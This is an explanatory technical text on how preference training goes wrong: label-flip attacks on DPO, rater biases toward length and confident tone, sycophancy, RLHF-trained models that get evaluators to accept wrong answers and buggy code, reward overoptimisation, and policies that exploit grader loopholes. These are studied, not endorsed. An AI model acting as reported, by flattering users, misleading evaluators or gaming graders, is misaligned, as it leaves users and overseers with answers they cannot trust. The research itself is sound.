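Every result above that relies on more data assumes that flips are independent of the responses, because only then do they tend to cancel. Errors that raters share or that someone has planned do not cancel. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who flips a limited number of labels, chosen to move the model towards a target policy. Their defences remove or downweight the pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most, without trying to identify which labels were flipped. For log-linear policies, Yang, Xu and Lai prove limits on how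 far such an attack can move the model when these defences are used. The defences make training less effective even when nobody attacks, because the pairs that would do the most harm if mislabelled are also among the most useful when labelled correctly.

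## What does training learn when raters share a bias?

Labelling errors can be correlated even without an attacker. If most raters like long answers, their mistakes favour the longer response, and collecting more labels repeats the error instead of averaging it out. Training then optimises what raters reward, which is quality plus a bonus for length.

In the A/B example, the good answer, A, has a reward 1 higher than B's. Suppose that B is longer, and that raters' liking for length adds 1.5 to its apparent reward. B then scores 0.5 higher than A, and raters pick A only 38% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 8%, compared with 65% if raters judged quality alone. Adding a thousand raters who share this bias would only make the estimate of that 38% more precise.

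With many labels per pair, random flips at a rate of up to 50% never push A's probability below the reference policy's 20%, but a shared bias that gives B a bonus above 1 does. Lowering β partly offsets random flips but magnifies a bias of this size. At β = 0.1, A's probability falls to about 0.2%.

### Longer answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The chosen responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries), but the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average.

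Raters' preference for longer answers can't be the whole explanation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers the trained model wrote. A slight bias in the labels apparently grew once the policy produced answers unlike those in the dataset. DPO can also lengthen answers in other ways, such as suppressing the end-of-response token, which Liu and colleagues observed at low β.

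Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α from the reward for every token. The DPO loss becomes

−log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. If the chosen response is longer, the new term accounts for part of the raters' preference and leaves less for the policy to learn. In the A/B example, choosing α so that the length difference is worth 1.5 brings A back to 65%.

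With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-controlled models had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than ordinary DPO models whose answers were equally short. However, the ordinary models wrote short answers because their β was 0.5, which also meant they had learned less from the preferences. At the same β, length control made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. That is still a decent result, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which GPT-4 win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later variant that shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

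By 2026, some developers had overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded.

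### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

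| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers that actually contained the most, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The figures are rough because they come from 300 answers in five styles, or about 60 per style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

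Overall quality ratings also tended to be higher for answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), and a factual error lowered them much less than a refusal did. Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that training amplifies the bias. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

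Reward models still had this bias in 2026. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers but not others. All five models tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. They accept that a hedged correct answer may deserve a lower score than a direct one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

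### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, which human raters had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those features with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

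The reward model used to train Claude 2 did worse on a harder test of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because Sharma and colleagues used another reward model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 samples, and the lack of explanation put the bare corrections at a disadvantage.

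In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user stated a false belief and sampled 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more samples made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

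Their theory explains how rater bias produces such a reward. It considers every pair with one agreeing and one correcting answer, and averages the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that they choose it 99% of the time. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

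Biased labels are probably only one cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 open checkpoints from five model families. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every checkpoint with further training. But that training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference optimisation. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased after that.

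It is also hard to say how much of this behaviour users would object to. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the research does not measure how people perceive the responses.

### Approval without correctness

A biased reward matters most if the trained model fools people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made evaluators more likely to approve their work.

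| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming reward checked code with a few simple tests, as the evaluators usually did. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on those tests.

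A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the story results. It found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, though it could still reward persuasive ones.

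Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general chatbot preferences, using a newer Llama model that could read the full stories and reason before answering. They also gave the stories to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the programming task, where the experiment's code had cut about a third of the prompts short.

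People accepted more wrong answers in the original study, so RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. But the story experiments mainly show what happens when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they are weak evidence about how often ordinary rater bias has this effect.

### When raters disagree for good reasons

When raters share a bias towards confident errors, an expert could point out the mistake, but expertise can't settle disagreements that come from different needs or tastes. A single reward fitted to everyone's labels has to combine these differing preferences, and the result may not match any rater's preferences.

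Suppose 60% of raters prefer brief answers and 40% prefer more detail. A prompt has a brief, a medium and a long answer. Raters compare each pair equally often and choose according to their own rankings.

| Answer | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Long | 3 | 2 | 20% | −1.24 |

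The fitted reward puts medium first, brief second and long last, which is neither group's ranking. It also predicts that raters will choose medium over brief 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. More data can't remove this error, because no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average share of comparisons won, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward can take any value. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. DPO fits the same model to its implicit rewards, so the result should apply to them too.

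The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says RLHF inherits this failing. In the example, the brief answer beats both of the others by 60% to 40% but comes second to the medium one. This may be a reasonable compromise, since medium is nobody's last choice. It is harder to defend the long answer's effect on the outcome, since brief would win if long were not in the dataset. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer brief pretended to like medium least, medium would win only 40% of its comparisons and brief would come first.

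Majorities can also outvote people who have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it has a value of 10 for the 20% who need it and −1 for everyone else. The average value is 1.2, but 80% of the labels accurately record a preference for leaving it out, so the learned reward also favours leaving it out.

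A developer can often separate mistaken labels from real preferences by giving raters more information. If raters change their choice after someone shows them the factual error, the original label was a mistake. If they still disagree with each other, treating the minority's labels as noise would discard a real preference. A preference for longer answers is difficult to classify because the extra text may be padding or something the reader needs.

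### Replacing the raters

One response to human bias is to use AI raters. Shapira and colleagues say their results support feedback based on explicit rules or model oversight, which might not inherit annotators' biases. The evidence on existing AI judges is less encouraging. Besides the length and confidence effects, Fein and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to the order of answers and to how closely a response resembles a particular language model's style. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

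AI raters may make shared bias worse in one respect, because a quirk in a single AI judge can affect every label in the dataset, whereas a group of people will differ in how much they like length or confidence.

Changing who rates the answers may be cheaper. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconceptions in those prompts. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts, collects data this way. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. Independent raters are not a complete solution, since the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had not written the prompts but still chose some persuasive falsehoods, especially on hard topics.

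### Correcting a known bias

A length term works only if the developer knows how much of the preference for length is a mistake. In the A/B example, raters choose A 38% of the time whether B's bonus of 1.5 comes entirely from padding or partly from useful detail. The labels are identical in both cases, so the developer has to estimate α from other data, such as expert ratings of answers with the same content at different lengths.

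Controlled pairs can provide that information. If both responses in a pair have the same length, the bonus cancels and the label reflects other qualities, as with the equal-heading pairs in Geng and colleagues' experiment. But matched pairs don't show how to score answers of different lengths. Park and colleagues' results suggest that even a slight length bias in the data can become a large one on the answers a trained model writes.

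Fein and colleagues instead use controlled pairs to edit the reward model. They collect pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as a hedge, and average the differences in the model's internal activations to get a direction for that feature. Removing this direction from the activations reduced the length, confidence and answer-order biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The method did not work well for sycophancy or sensitivity to a model's style, which apparently do not correspond to a single direction.

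To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty stops training from making agreement more common than it was under the reference policy, with the smallest possible change from the ordinary RLHF optimum, measured by KL divergence. Suppose B is the agreeing answer in the A/B example and rater bias has put its reward 0.5 above A's. The penalty is then 0.5, which makes the rewards equal and returns A's probability to 20%. That is better than the 8% that results without the penalty, but far below the 65% that unbiased labels would give. Using the penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training.

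### Keeping preferences apart

Training separate rewards for different groups would recover both rankings in the brief-and-long example. This requires enough labels from each group and a way to tell which group a user belongs to. It doesn't help with a bias that every group shares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related case, in which raters had followed two different instructions. Half of Anthropic's comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, but the usual combined reward model is trained on both without labels to distinguish them. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training. The model trained only on helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The harmlessness model was no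 better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a developer would still have to decide how to combine the two.

When nobody has recorded the group or instruction behind each label, their alternative is to predict a range of possible rewards for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagree. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range lowered the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. This caution suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. In the Pell Grant case, it could work against the minority, because information that some users value highly and others dislike would get a low score.

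A better estimator can fix only some of the problems caused by a wrong Bradley–Terry model. If individual raters' rewards vary around the average in the same way for every response, the standard fit still ranks responses by average reward, even when the variation does not have the shape the model assumes. This condition fails when raters belong to groups with different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can then always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

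Shapira and colleagues give a bound for when the model fits imperfectly. Suppose all true and predicted choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average. The bound then guarantees that the reward favours agreement only if the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer exceed 0.05/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.56, which corresponds to choosing it about 64% of the time. Smaller biases may still make the reward favour agreement.

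Comparisons don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares does recover the average across raters, so in the Pell Grant example it would favour mentioning the grant. The method requires raters to use the scale in comparable ways, and it gives more influence to raters with extreme preferences, whether or not those preferences are justified.

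## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised hard?

A reward model makes mistakes even when its raters have no bias, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Mild optimisation usually still improves the policy. If training continues, the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates, and true quality falls while measured reward keeps rising. This overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

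### Finding the peak

Plotting true quality throughout training would require a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard, so any mismatch between proxy and gold scores came from the proxies.

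They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This moves the output away from the original policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the rise in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: g·d − c·d²

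reinforcement learning: g·d − c·d·log d.

The constants g and c depend on the method and the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results at n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = g/(2c), where the gain is g²/(4c). With the illustrative values g = 1 and c = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4.

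| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of ten samples gives most of the benefit, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives less than choosing the best of ten. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(g/c − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the peak gain is c·d. If g = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is about 20, and falls to zero at a divergence of about 148.

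Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Larger proxy reward models were overoptimised less. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its performance peaked at almost the same divergence.

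Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 4 points above the mean score are then, on average, 2 points above the mean quality. Selecting for higher scores therefore keeps improving quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

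Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimised responses are unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. They prove that no method can gain more than

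s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

from M comparisons and a KL budget of K, where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most generous case, p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. The largest useful KL budget rises from 7.6 to 14.5.

Tests of this relationship used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), even with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

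The theorem limits the gain in quality but does not imply that quality will fall. The proxy in its proof scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, so raising the average proxy score raises expected quality by the same amount. Overoptimisation therefore requires a reward model that systematically overrates the responses optimisation selects.

### The same curve without a reward model

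DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

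For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation, so the models were not exploiting length alone.

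The reinforcement learning formula fitted the DPO results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that the underlying process is the same as in RLHF.

The causes may well differ between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores some of them too highly. DPO never scores new responses, but Kim and colleagues showed that its loss can stay low while probability shifts to text outside the preference pairs. In a small simulation by Rafailov and colleagues, all three losses moved substantial probability to such text.

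The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The location of the peak is less clear for current models, because the DPO experiments only used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the error

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. The policy can then earn an enormous average reward by occasionally giving a response that the reward model greatly overrates.

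The table compares a heavy-tailed error distribution with a light-tailed one. In every row, the policy more often produces responses with errors above a threshold t, which raises its average reward by at least 10.

| Original chance of an error above t | t | New chance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
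| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach the same reward with less KL divergence by relying on more extreme errors, and the divergence it needs shrinks towards zero. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence also has almost no improvement in quality. The closed form for the RLHF optimum also does not apply, because the sum Z is infinite at every β and the objective therefore has no maximum. Real models have a finite number of possible responses, so Z is finite, but a large enough range of errors has much the same effect.

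The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase reward and KL divergence together, which might still improve quality. A bounded reward rules out this failure, but it can distort the goal when the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

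Light tails alone do not make a weak penalty safe. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β can raise average quality without limit. Independence is essential. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, but no errors for the rest. The reward is right on average at every level of quality. However, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting ever harder brings average quality towards 1 instead of infinity. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses the better ones still have an advantage.)

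The reward models tested in 2024 did not appear to have heavy tails. The rewards from Starling 7B-alpha were approximately normally distributed on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a policy had produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They conclude that the overoptimisation seen in 2022 probably came from errors related to quality, although OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the public ones.

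### One lucky comparison, or one unlucky one

Sparse data can cause reward hacking even when the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose a dataset compares two good answers with each other a thousand times, and compares one of them with a poor answer only once. If the good answer's reward is 1 higher, the poor answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, DPO can keep raising its probability relative to the good answer's, as it can for the winner of any pair with only one label. The thousand other labels do not prevent this, because they constrain only the ratio between the two good answers.

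In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove a version of this for a problem with three possible responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy that cannot make any response more than e times as likely as another. With a probability of at least 9.9%, the trained policy's expected reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best such policy. This holds for DPO, IPO and SimPO, for any dataset size and any β. Staying close to the reference policy does not prevent this shortfall, because the reference policy may already give a poor response a substantial probability.

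Chance can also make a good starting model worse. If an excellent response appears in only one pair and happens to lose, training makes the model less likely to produce it. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case in which the starting policy is already the best available, but DPO lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 9.9%.

Their first remedy, POWER, looks for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. In practice, it minimises

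−log σ(β · [u(y_w) − u(y_l)]) − ηβ · log π(y_w)/|y_w|, where u(y) = (log π(y) + 1)/|y|.

The first term resembles SimPO's loss, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. This second term weights each response by how often it is chosen, so a single win by chance has little effect. In the hard example with 100 pairs, an η of just over 0.05 is enough to recover the best policy.

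POWER does not protect a good response that loses by chance, so Rashidinejad and Tian also let the labels change during training. After each step, a pair's label moves part of the way towards the value that would make the pair's gradient zero. If the pair is rarely compared, the label reaches that value before the policy has moved far, so the policy stays near its starting point. The policy learns the recorded preference first when the pair is compared often.

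It is unclear how well this distinction applies to real data, where almost all pairs are equally rare because they appear only once. Any extra trust in well-covered pairs would have to come from similar pairs sharing the network's parameters, an effect the theorem does not model.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B models. In the "base" setups, the preference data came from other models, while in the "instruct" setups the starting model generated both responses in each pair. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

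| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Changing the labels added 2 to 4 points in every setup. In the HelpSteer2 base setup, the full method lowered the score on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, by only 0.6 points, compared with 13.7 for SimPO. But these results do not show how often lucky and unlucky comparisons occur in practice. SimPO, which does not correct for either, achieves about half of the gain over DPO in the first column, so length normalisation may explain much of the improvement.

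### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be very slow even when accuracy is perfect, because the training gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are, and accuracy depends only on their order.

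The variance of the reward over the policy's own responses measures this separation. In the A/B example, where the policy gives the good answer 20% of the time, scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16. Scores of 0.5 and 0 rank the answers in the same order but have a variance of only 0.04. By the theorem, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

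Multiplying every score by a constant would solve the toy problem, so the experiments put all reward models on the same scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it clearly separates responses the policy rarely writes but gives similar scores to the policy's usual responses.

The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a stronger reward model as the ground truth. The table shows two of the five proxy reward models, which were trained on either the policy's own answers or UltraFeedback's. It also shows the ground truth and a compressed copy of it, which keeps every ranking but puts the scores closer together.

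| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed copy improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first two passes, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the inclusion of the deliberately compressed one partly explains why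 accuracy looks useless.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With a proxy reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can suit every developer.

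Benchmark results broadly agree. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Accuracy is a better guide for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores were better at choosing among a 13-billion-parameter model's code and mathematics answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that its scores predict best-of-n performance well, but it describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. It advises developers to adapt the recipe behind a top reward model to their own setup, because simply downloading the model may not work.

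Newer benchmarks still only weakly predict how reward models perform in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and their ranking after PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. A more direct test would be to train the intended policy briefly with the reward model and have a separate judge evaluate the result.

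### Automatic graders and wrong answer keys

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs tests. These graders also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers which found that 38.5% were correct. The grader had rejected these mostly because it could not handle their language, format or notation.

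Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability m. The expected reward is then 1 − m for a correct answer and f for a wrong one, so correct answers receive more on average as long as f + m is below one. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the consequences for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. In the paper's idealised model, accuracy rises if f + m is below one, drifts if it equals one and falls if it is above one.

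This rule assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a certain phrase, which 1% of wrong answers do. The error rates sum to just 0.11. But a wrong answer with the phrase scores 1, while a correct answer scores 0.9 on average, so the highest-scoring policy always gives a wrong answer containing the phrase.

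Experiments confirm that a grader's low error rate can be misleading. In one set of arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the grader instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that the effects of systematic errors are hard to predict from a grader's overall error rate.

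Loopholes in a grader do not cause this damage if the policy cannot learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that accept some faulty programs. Close to half of the reward that leaked through these tests went to code with real bugs, but training did not make wrong code more common in any of three model families.

Wrong answer keys are harder to average out than random mistakes by the grader, because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time the question appears. The damage is greatest when the key contains an error the model already tends to make. In experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, replacing 10% of the keys with the model's own wrong answers lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. About 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were actually correct, so even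 the clean keys had missed some correct answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five newer algorithms with 50% noise, and none did better than GRPO.

### Why random rewards sometimes help

Models differ greatly in how much reward noise they withstand. According to Gupta and Joshi, when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

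Some models improve even when the reward is random. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. With the same random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so Qwen's improvement must have had another source.

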